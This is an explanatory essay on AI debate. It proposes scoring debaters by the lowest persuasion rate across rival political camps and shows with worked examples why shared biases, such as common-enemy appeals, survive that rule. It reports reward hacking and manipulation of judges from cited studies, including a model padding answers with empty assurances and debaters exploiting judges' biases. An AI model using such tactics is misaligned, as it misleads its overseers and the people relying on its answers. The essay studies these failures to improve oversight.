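# Common-enemy and shared-bias appeals in AI debates scored by rival political groups

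## What is cross-group persuasion scoring, and why use it?

Cross-group persuasion scoring is a proposed way to decide which of two AI systems has won an argument about a political question. The judges come from rival political groups, and a system earns reward only as far as it persuades judges in every group. The hope is that a system then has little to gain from flattering one group's identity, because whatever it wins there it loses among the others. The rule adds to debate, an older method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check unaided.

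### How debate works

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their answers, but this stops working once the answers are too hard for a human to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to find faults in the first one's answers. The two systems, called debaters, see the same question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater towards whatever makes it more likely to win.

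Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to settle this last point, since a debater with a better reply would have used it. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of the passport problem alone.

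The case for AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a lying debater faces an opponent with the skill and motive to find the flaw, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge with modest computing power can solve problems in a class called NP by checking single answers, but by watching two perfect debaters the same judge can solve those in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in long board games. They said this was only an analogy, and that experiments were needed to find out whether the claim holds for human judges.

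Eight years on, the evidence is encouraging but uneven. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found that debates on little-known scientific developments raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results for AI judges were mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) showed that training on debates makes AI systems less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. It left "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be checked automatically, for later work.

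### Questions without an answer key

Judges have biases, and debaters who train to win will tend to find them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had been rewritten to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for jargon or length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

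The detective stories came with solutions, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. Known answers can also help judges improve. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an early version of debate in which judges learn, over many questions, whether they got each one right. Bowman worried that even these judges might have blind spots that no amount of correction would remove.

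Suppose Debater A argues that a country should put a tariff on imported solar panels, and Debater B argues against it. Parts of the dispute are factual, such as how much panel prices would rise and how many factory jobs the tariff would save. But the judges must also decide how many factory jobs would justify a slower switch to solar power, which is a question of value. And they must decide whether relying on foreign panels would leave the country exposed in a future crisis, which is a question of strategy, and events will test only the policy the country adopts. No one has an answer key for any of these questions. If the judges vote according to their prejudices, no one can show them that they were wrong, and the debaters train on the prejudiced verdict.

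Researchers have mostly avoided such questions for this reason. Carro and colleagues explain that politically polarized topics often lack an objective truth against which to score the judges. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), did use subjective questions, so it could not measure judges' accuracy.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues already granted that a reader could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also listed as a concern belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. One fix they suggested was to take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. This helps much less when the judges share a bias than when they err in different directions.

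Suppose the country has two camps, left and right, each divided over the tariff. The left has climate campaigners who want cheap panels and trade unionists who want factories. The right has free traders and economic nationalists. An all-left panel hears Debater B make a sober case about prices and installation rates, and half the judges side with B. Then B adds a line: the tariff is the right's latest scheme to strangle clean energy. Now 65% side with B. (These figures are invented, like all the others in the tariff example.)

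The added line works by reminding left-wing judges which side people like them are supposed to be on. It contains nothing about what the tariff would do. This is a partisan cue, meaning wording that gains support in one camp by appealing to that camp's identity and loses support in the other. A debater trained with all-left panels will learn to include one every time. Debater A can dispute B's claim about the right's motives, but a subtler cue may contain no false statement to refute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it.

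### The scoring rule

Put both camps on the panel. Let s1 be the share of left-camp judges whom a debater persuades, and s2 the share of right-camp judges. Cross-group scoring then pays the debater

reward = min(s1, s2),

the smaller of the two shares. A debater who persuades 90% of one camp and 20% of the other earns 0.2.

A simpler idea would be to mix the panel and count heads, giving each camp equal weight. The trouble is that a partisan cue can still turn a profit under a headcount, if it wins more judges in one camp than it costs in the other. Say that B's line about strangling clean energy gains 15 points on the left and loses 10 on the right:

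| Debater B's speech | Left (s1) | Right (s2) | Average | min(s1, s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in both camps, no cue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Level in both camps, with cue | 65% | 40% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Behind on the left, no cue | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Behind on the left, with cue | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |

Where B starts level, the cue raises the average and lowers the minimum, so only the minimum discourages it. The bottom half of the table is less comfortable. If B starts out weak on the left, an appeal to left-wing identity pays under either rule. In general, a cue pays under the minimum when the debater trails in the flattered camp by more than the cue costs in the other one. So the rule does not abolish partisan cues. It makes them worthless to a debater who is doing equally well in both camps, and it pushes debaters towards that position. (A pair of opposite cues, one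 for each camp, could in principle still pay, though a debater who insults both camps in one speech will probably not keep the gains from either.)

The rule also means the game is no longer zero-sum. If every judge must pick one debater and A's shares in the two camps are s1 and s2, then A earns min(s1, s2) and B earns 1 − max(s1, s2). The two rewards add up to 1 − |s1 − s2|, so both debaters lose when the verdict splits along camp lines. Irving and colleagues wanted a zero-sum game because debaters with something to gain together might collude. Rewarding each debater with its own minimum less the opponent's would make the game zero-sum again. But for A that difference is s1 + s2 − 1, which is the headcount again, so partisan cues would again be rewarded. Keeping the protection of min(s1, s2) therefore means accepting a game that is not zero-sum.

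In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) had already used the minimum across groups to rank statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours content approved by people who usually disagree.

### Maximum equal approval

The largest relevant study concerns AI systems' answers to political questions, with no debate involved. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, wanted a definition of political neutrality that researchers could measure. For a user's question x and an AI response y, they write s1(x, y) and s2(x, y) for the approval that the response receives from people on each side of the issue. A response lies on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other possible response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.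 From the responses on the frontier they choose the most balanced:

y* = the response y in P(x) with the smallest |s1(x, y) − s2(x, y)|.

This is called maximum equal approval. Balance alone would be too weak a standard, since a response that both sides hate equally has an approval gap of zero. The frontier condition rules out such a response whenever there is another that both sides would like better.

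Stray and colleagues also consider other ways to measure imbalance. One is to pick the response with the highest min(s1, s2), which is the debate rule with approval in place of persuasion. They show that the choice of measure makes no difference in theory, provided that the frontier is continuous and crosses the line s1 = s2. Moving along the frontier in either direction from the crossing point raises one side's approval only by lowering the other's, so the gap widens and the minimum drops. The most balanced point on the frontier is therefore also the point with the highest minimum.

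To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 American policy disputes that are largely about values, including abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. They took ten questions on each from Reddit, ranging in tone from neutral to heavily slanted. Five AI models answered every question as they normally would. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, bringing the total to 1,600 responses. The balanced answer had a brief opening, one short paragraph for each side and a closing note on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one response per issue without knowing where it came from. They marked their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree)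 to 1 (strongly agree).

On each of the 20 issues, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced response did best, averaging 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. It was on the frontier of the tested responses for 85% of the issues and was the point of maximum equal approval for 60%, compared with at most 15% for any other type of response. The 0.68 and 0.69 scores are average ratings, not percentages of people who approved, and both are slightly below "agree" (0.75).

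Balance lowered ratings surprisingly little. People rated the answer written from their own side about 0.75, and on average they rated the balanced answer, which also gave the other side a paragraph, less than a tenth of the scale lower. Some drops were larger, though. On abortion, conservatives rated the balanced answer 26 points lower than the one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute drops of this size to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote about a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There is no place for school vouchers, period".

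The study is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can agree on what a decent account of their disagreement looks like, but much weaker evidence that a debater could win both camps over to one answer. Participants gave their position before reading the response but not again afterwards, so the study measured approval, not persuasion. The balanced response also succeeded because it took no side, which Debater A cannot do while arguing for a tariff. The one-sided responses look more like a debater's speech, and they scored about 0.75 with the side they favoured and under 0.5 with the other.

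The groups are also defined differently. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each of 20 issues, which did not include tariffs. A political camp, by contrast, can contain both supporters and opponents of a tariff. That may make a debater's task easier, since each camp starts with some sympathetic judges.

### Rival camps as a check on manipulation

The best argument for cross-group scoring is that each camp will object to manipulation aimed against it. When Debater B calls the tariff a scheme to strangle clean energy, a right-wing judge who wants the tariff to help a local panel factory knows the description is unfair and resents it. Left-wing judges have less reason to notice or care. Debate already relies on the opposing debater to expose bad arguments. Cross-group scoring adds a second adversary, a judge who knows first-hand what their own camp believes.

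Stray and colleagues reason similarly about AI answers. They want an answer to include each side's strongest arguments, but "strongest" cannot just mean "most persuasive", because deception can also be persuasive. They know of no standard for telling fair persuasion from manipulation that is both widely accepted and universally applicable, so they propose letting the people on each side judge. They expect people to disapprove of a weak version of their own case and of a misleading version of their opponents', so an answer that both sides rate highly would have to be both strong and fair.

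Stray and colleagues hypothesise from this that seeking maximum equal approval should push AI systems towards factuality. If people object to misleading arguments, an answer that misleads in one side's favour will lose approval from the other. If factual and rational arguments are also more persuasive than the weaker ones placed next to them, the resulting answers should spread true beliefs too. The researchers acknowledge that they tested neither point. Their participants rated how fair and how agreeable the responses were, mostly on issues that no fact would settle.

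The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on the manipulation hurting some of the judges. Debater B's line about the right did so, and the right-wing judges penalized B for it. But suppose Debater A argues for the tariff by dwelling on the wickedness of a foreign panel manufacturer that left and right dislike equally. The judges learn nothing more about prices or jobs, yet support for A rises from 50% to 60% in both camps, and so does min(s1, s2). The manufacturer's workers are not among the judges, and neither camp has any reason to object on their behalf.

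## Why do shared biases survive a test that both camps must pass?

The attack on the foreign manufacturer pays because the reward depends only on how many judges in each camp change their minds, and not on why they do. To see this more exactly, suppose that a speech's effect on camp g is the sum of three parts:

effect on g = m + p_g + b.

Here m is merit, the support that the speech earns by giving reasons that bear on the question. The partisan effect, p_g, is what its partisan cues win or lose in camp g, and it differs from one camp to the other. The last part, b, comes from shared bias, a disposition common to all the camps that moves their verdicts for reasons that do not bear on the question. Since m and b are the same in both camps, they come out of the minimum:

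min(effect on left, effect on right) = m + b + min(p_left, p_right).

A partisan cue makes the last term negative, but b adds to the reward point for point, exactly as m does.

Replacing the minimum with another formula would not help, because each camp's score contains m and b only as the sum m + b. Any rule based only on the two scores will therefore reward a speech with 20 points of merit and no bias the same as an otherwise identical one with 5 points of merit and 15 of bias. The gap between the camps' scores, p_left − p_right, depends only on partisan cues, so it cannot separate merit from shared bias.

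The model favors evidence in one way by assuming that good reasons persuade both camps equally. In practice, a finding that the tariff would slow solar installation will matter more to a climate campaigner than to an economic nationalist. Evidence that persuades unevenly loses reward under the minimum unless the debater balances it with evidence that matters more to the other camp, while an attack on a company that both camps dislike equally needs no balancing.

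### A speech of ten sentences

Suppose Debater A has ten sentences in which to defend the tariff. A sentence of evidence, such as an estimate of the factory jobs it would save, earns 2 points in each camp. A partisan cue for the left, perhaps a jibe about right-wing free traders selling out workers, earns 5 points on the left and loses 4 on the right. A cue for the right does the reverse. A common-enemy sentence, which sets the judges against the foreign manufacturer, earns 3 points in each camp. (The points measure how far a camp moves towards A. They are not percentages of judges.)

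| Debater A's ten sentences | Left | Right | Reward if the left judges alone | Reward under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All cues for the left | 50 | −40 | 50 | −40 |
| Five cues for each camp | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All common-enemy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With left-wing judges alone, cues for the left win easily. When the score is the minimum across both camps, they are the worst choice in the table. Adding cues for the right barely helps, since each pair of opposite cues produces a net gain of only one point per camp. The rule therefore removes A's largest exploit and cuts the best manipulative speech's lead over the honest one from 30 points to 10.

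Under cross-group scoring, no mixture of ten sentences does better than ten attacks on the manufacturer. The lower of the two camps' scores can never exceed their average, and an attack adds 3 points to that average, while a sentence of evidence adds 2 and a cue adds 0.5. A debater trained with left-wing judges alone would not have attacked the manufacturer, because cues score higher with those judges.

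Evidence wins in this model only if a sentence of evidence earns more than a common-enemy sentence. If the manufacturer were only mildly unpopular and each attack earned 1.5 points, evidence would win by 20 to 15. Evidence would also win if anything else took more than a point off each attack, such as judges resenting the tactic or Debater B rebutting it effectively.

Attacks probably also lose force with repetition. Suppose the first earns 3 points, the second 2.5, the third 2 and so on, while each sentence of evidence still earns 2. Debater A's best speech then has two attacks and eight sentences of evidence, and scores 21.5 (a third attack would only tie with evidence). This speech would look respectable, but A would include the two attacks whether or not the tariff was a good idea, and they could decide a close debate.

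### The same sum in Community Notes

The social network X already uses a form of bridging-based ranking in Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch when the network was called Twitter. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful:

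rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of users to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of this user. The product f_u·f_n accounts for viewpoint. The algorithm infers a scale of viewpoints from past ratings, so no one has to label users as left-wing or right-wing. On that scale, f_u is the user's position and f_n is the note's slant, and their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of the note's helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

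In a small example of how the score behaves, μ and i_u are 0, half the users have f_u = 1, and the other half have f_u = −1.

| Note | Rating where f_u = 1 | Rating where f_u = −1 | Slant f_n | Score i_n | Minimum rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accurate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Appeals to a shared bias | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the partisan note, i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0, so both terms are 0.5. The score stays at 0.5 even if 90 users from the friendly side and only 10 from the hostile side rate the note, while a simple average would be 0.9. The algorithm thus stops a note from winning through its own side's turnout. The minimum gives the partisan note a lower score, but both measures rank the shared-bias note above the accurate one.

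Suppose each rating equals m + b + p × f_u, where m is merit, b is the bias all raters share, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and p is how strongly that viewpoint affects the rating. The algorithm will then find f_n = p and i_n = m + b. The viewpoint term, f_n × f_u, can absorb only what varies with viewpoint, so the shared bias ends up in the score, i_n.

The real algorithm also penalizes large values, and it penalizes μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. It therefore explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before raising the note's score. The example leaves out these penalties, so its scores can't be compared with the 0.40 that a note needed on Twitter. Adding the penalties would shrink the scores of the accurate note and the shared-bias note in the same proportion, without changing their order.

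Konya and colleagues scored their Israeli and Palestinian statements using both the minimum and a version of the Community Notes score that penalizes any slant toward one camp. The penalty is a sensible guard against partisan statements, but it doesn't catch appeals to a bias that both camps share, because those don't slant toward either one.

Wojcik and colleagues pointed out that raters may agree on a weakly sourced note because it appeals to assumptions they all take for granted, and they ran survey experiments to check whether the selected notes informed readers. The worry is greater when an AI system trains on the score. Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose such training in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note, calculate the expected i_n and use it as the reward. They warn of "helpfulness hacking",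 in which the AI system learns to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. In the example above, a system that writes accurate notes scores 0.6 and could gain another 0.4 by learning to tell everyone what they like to hear.

### Juries that err together

Agreement between rivals seems to be good evidence for a conclusion because we expect rivals to make different mistakes. Suppose the majority in each camp answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If the camps' errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If they always err together, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time, so consulting the second camp doesn't improve accuracy.

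Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) applies this reasoning to panels of any size. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors vote independently, the accuracy of the majority rises with the number of jurors and approaches certainty. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that independence requires the state of the world (the defendant's guilt or innocence) to be the latest common cause of the votes. But in a courtroom the latest common cause is usually a body of evidence that all the jurors have seen. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them, and adding jurors doesn't correct the error.

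Judges in an AI debate all read the same transcript, just as jurors all see the same evidence. The judges may be worse off, because debaters write every line of the transcript to win, while most courtroom evidence wasn't created to persuade a jury. The organisers can't simply look for judges with less in common. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence: judges who have all learned the relevant facts about solar panels are better at the task but also more alike.

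Panels of AI judges give an idea of how much correlated errors can cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven model families to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

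effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never bring the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong, which should have happened less than once. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli supplied them with the right answers.

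*SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same dependence among judges of product labels for online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a mixed panel helps, but less than one might hope. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

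The comparison with juries is imperfect. Jury theorems are about questions with right answers, and much of the tariff dispute has none. They also take the jurors' errors as given, whereas a debater searches for errors to exploit. If two camps had almost uncorrelated errors on ordinary questions but shared one strong prejudice, a debater who found it could appeal to it in every debate, and the average correlation would badly understate the risk. Partisan errors, however, are better for cross-group scoring than independent ones. A cue that pushes the left towards A and the right towards B produces errors in opposite directions, and cross-group scoring depends on this contrast. It works best when errors are negatively correlated, a case the jury literature has less reason to discuss.

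### Cows on grass

One machine learning method resembles cross-group scoring more closely because it is designed to discard whatever works in one setting but not in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces it with the example of classifying pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

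The remedy, called invariant risk minimization (IRM), is to keep the training pictures in separate groups, or environments, instead of shuffling them together. Perhaps 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but differs in strength, which suggests that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. IRM tests for features from which the same prediction rule is the best one in every environment, so it keeps the animal's shape and rejects grass.

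Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on telling low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in all three. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on colour and scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 75% possible without colour.

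"Invariant Risk Minimization" mentions in passing that different groups of people could serve as environments. If the two camps are the environments, we can ask which features of a speech predict a judge's support in both. A partisan cue predicts support on the left and opposition on the right, so it is unstable, like a grassy background used to identify cows in photos. The attack on the manufacturer predicts support equally well in both camps. It passes the stability test as well as evidence does, so IRM would keep it.

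This limitation belongs to the method itself. Arjovsky and colleagues say it works only if the environments are diverse, so two random halves of one dataset will not do. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured how much diversity is enough for classifying texts. They planted misleading words in reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and varied how much better those words predicted the label in one training environment than in the other. Even a small gap often allowed IRM to start discarding the planted words, and accuracy tended to improve as the gap widened. With no gap, IRM became equivalent to ordinary training. The method also worked on a more natural shortcut. The task was to infer people's professions from their biographies, and the link between gender and profession was reversed in the test. IRM raised accuracy from 43% to 79%,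 but the researchers had first made that link stronger in one training environment than in the other.

Whether a bias is shared therefore depends on who is on the panel. If workers from the foreign manufacturer had their own judges, and each attack lost 4 points with them, the minimum score for ten attacks would be −40 and A would drop them. Left-wing and right-wing judges can disagree widely about taxes and abortion without disagreeing about this company.

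Cross-group scoring is weaker than IRM in one respect, because it can reward cues that are not stable across camps. Taking the minimum across camps is closer to what Arjovsky and colleagues call robust learning, which minimizes the worst error in any environment. They prove that, under technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the errors, and they show that it can fail to find the stable features. In the tariff debate, for example, a debater who trails on the left can raise the minimum score with a left-wing cue. A method that required stability would reject the cue regardless of the score.

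The digits used with IRM have labels, which a political debate lacks, so a researcher can test whether a classifier fails in a new environment. Even with labels, IRM is not fully dependable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple case in which IRM chooses, from among the stable predictors, one that does worse in new environments.

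### Reward models with a flaw in common

The nearest parallel in AI training is the reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train a second system, which may learn to exploit errors in the scores instead of writing better answers. This is called reward hacking. One defence is to use several reward models, called an ensemble, in the hope that when one overrates an answer, the others will not.

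Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this defence on summaries and on a digital assistant's replies. For each task, they trained 25 reward models in five families whose training differed from the earliest stage onward. In one test, a system generated up to 64 summaries of a post, and they kept the one that the reward models scored highest. Mixing families improved the results. A larger model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from one family and 90% with one from each family.

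The mixed ensemble did not help with mistakes that every family made. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's original preference data were lists, and people had liked these no better than other answers. After training against the mixed ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy, in which case they became short and left out numbers. All five reward models rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried scoring each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, which is the counterpart of min(s1, s2), and found that this generally worked worse than the other ways of combining them.

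A later paper, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), explains why. It writes each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. (It also allows for a constant offset, which doesn't affect which response wins.) If we add to the quality any quantity h that varies from response to response, and subtract h from every judge's error, the scores stay the same. So the scores alone cannot distinguish a good response from one that all the judges overrate by the same amount, just as the camps' verdicts cannot separate m from b.

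They also work out what happens when a system searches for high scores. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, the average error of k judges has variance

v = (variance of the shared part) + (variance of the individual part) / k.

More judges shrink only the second term. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the system submits the highest-scoring of N responses, the panel will overrate that response by at most √(2v ln N) on average. The bound rises with N, so a harder search can find worse errors, and if the judges share an error no number of them will bring the bound down to zero. In a test with five AI judges and 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems, taking the lowest score picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time and taking the average 10.0%, a difference well within chance. (Both figures are low because the system under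 test rarely solved a problem.)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an imperfect reward still produces real improvement if that reward is close enough to the true one. It argues for ensembles on the grounds that averaging several reward models brings the reward closer. Shared biases can still survive, because averaging removes the error from individual models' quirks but not the error common to all of them.

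Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed this during training. They gave a small language model school mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how confidently an AI evaluator said that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to pad its answers with empty assurances that they were correct. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found wording that most of them would endorse. Telling the evaluator the right answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented it. That remedy is easy to apply in mathematics but unavailable for the value questions in the tariff debate.

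These results carry over to political judges only in part. Reward models in an ensemble often learn from the same examples and differ mainly by chance, so they would be expected to share many flaws. Left and right differ systematically, and on partisan matters they differ in opposite directions. Because of this greater difference, the minimum score's poor performance in ensembles is little reason to think it would fail against partisan cues. The parallel holds on matters that do not divide the camps. The left and the right in one country share a language, a history and a set of foreign rivals, and results on reward models cannot show how strongly a debater could move people in both camps by invoking them.

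## Do common enemies and shared identities bring rival camps together?

When Debater A attacks the foreign panel manufacturer, it draws on the old idea that a common enemy unites rivals. Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US-Iran crisis*, trace the idea back to a Sanskrit treatise on warfare from the fourth century BC. People still use it to explain why American politics was less divided during the Cold War. Over the past decade, researchers have tested it on Democrats and Republicans, with conflicting results.

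Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of the rival party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy. Cross-group scoring instead rewards a debater when both camps accept its answer, whether or not they like each other.

### How an enemy could make allies of rivals

The best-known theory is the common in-group identity model, which the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed with colleagues around 1990. It starts from the observation that people favour their own group, but which group they see as their own depends on the situation. A left-wing trade unionist and a right-wing economic nationalist belong to rival camps but are citizens of the same country. If something makes them think more about their country than their camps, each may recategorize the other as "one of us". The nation then becomes their common in-group, and they extend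 to all of it the favouritism they used to reserve for their camp. *Can Democrats and Republicans like each other?* (2024) reviews research in which the model held up in schools, universities and workplaces. A foreign enemy is one way to make people think of the nation, though a national holiday might work just as well.

A threat could also make people pay less attention to group boundaries without creating a new "us". Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019) looked for this effect in memory errors, in experiments that Felicitas Flade describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants saw a series of statements, each with the name or face of a speaker, and later had to recall who said what. When people can't remember the speaker, they have to guess, and their wrong guesses show how they sorted the speakers. If they mix up one Arab speaker with another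 but rarely with a Jewish speaker, they have been sorting the speakers by group.

The speakers discussed either neutral topics such as daily life or a common threat such as terrorism or disease. When they discussed a threat, participants made fewer mistakes along the lines of race or gender, and the same happened with Jewish and Arab speakers. The speakers did not have to like each other, cooperate or share a goal, and the effect appeared even when the threat did not affect the participants. This matters for AI debate because the judges on a panel may never meet and have no joint project. Muzafer Sherif's summer-camp studies, by contrast, gave rival groups a task to complete together. But Flade and colleagues tested race, gender and ethnicity, not party. People can also stop sorting speakers into groups without agreeing with them.

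The proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" has a theory of its own, which the psychologist Fritz Heider set out in the 1940s and 1950s. Heider argued that people want their likes and dislikes to fit together. In the usual formal version, each relationship among three parties gets a plus or a minus, and the triangle is balanced when the three signs multiply to a plus. Take a left-wing judge who dislikes the manufacturer. Let x be how this judge thinks the right feels about the manufacturer, and y how the judge feels about the right. Balance requires

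(−1) × x × y = +1, so y = −x.

If the judge believes that the right also dislikes the manufacturer, then x = −1 and y = +1, as in the proverb. If the judge believes that the right is friendly with the manufacturer, then x = +1 and y = −1, and the judge has one more reason to dislike the right. So whether the theory predicts unity or division depends on where each camp believes the other stands, and that belief can be wrong.

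### Experiments that found some warming

Levendusky (2018), in *Americans, Not Partisans*, tested the common in-group model by heightening some participants' sense of being American shortly before asking about the parties, a technique called priming. Participants rated both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the primed group rated the rival party about 5 degrees warmer than the control group did. Republicans also became warmer towards President Obama while Democrats did not, so the prime had probably done more than put everyone in a patriotic mood. Primed participants had more good things to say about the rival party, but no fewer bad things. Two further experiments with weaker primes, such as asking people how American they felt, found smaller effects in the same direction.

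Levendusky also tested for the effect outside the laboratory with a 2008 survey that interviewed about 6,000 people on randomly chosen dates. People interviewed close to the Fourth of July were between 1.72 and 3.63 points warmer towards the other party's presidential candidate. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020), in *No additional evidence that proximity to the July 4th holiday*, followed 363 people through nine surveys in the summer of 2019 and found no such change. Their measure was slightly different (willingness to be friends with people on the other side), so both results could be right. Versteegen's result in *Recognizing What Is (Not) Shared* is harder to explain away. Versteegen adapted Levendusky's original prime for nationally representative samples in six Western democracies, and it failed to bring partisans closer in any of them.

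Debater A's attack on the manufacturer needs an enemy, while appeals to a shared identity do not. *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?* (Kaiser and Seier, 2023) is a closer test of that kind of attack. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 1,403 American partisans each read one of three short news articles. One described the invasion as a threat to American interests. Another began the same way but then described the quarrel between Republicans and Democrats over President Biden's response. The control group's article was about how raindrops move on car windshields.

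In the control group, people rated their own party 51.4 degrees warmer than the rival one. The gap was 2.9 degrees smaller among those who read about the Russian threat, so about 94% of it remained. This drop was statistically significant only after Kaiser and Seier adjusted for participants' backgrounds and political attitudes, and only on a one-sided test, which counts only change in the predicted direction. They had committed to this analysis in advance, but the result is still weak evidence.

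Their second measure was a game for real money. Two players each choose A or B, and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose A, the first player gets 35 cents and the second gets 5. If both choose B, the first gets 15 and the second gets 35. A first player who chooses B gives up 20 cents so that the partner can gain 30. About 40% of first players in the control group chose B, and the invasion article raised that share by roughly 6.5 percentage points.

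Cooperation rose by the same amount whether the partner came from the player's own party or the other one, so players' preference for their own side did not shrink. Kaiser and Seier accept that lower affective polarization therefore can't explain the extra cooperation. They suggest instead that people who think their group is under threat try harder to help it, including the members they already favoured.

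The article about the quarrel over Biden worked as well as the one without it, although the researchers had expected a reminder of partisan conflict to cancel the effect.

### Experiments in which the enemy did not help

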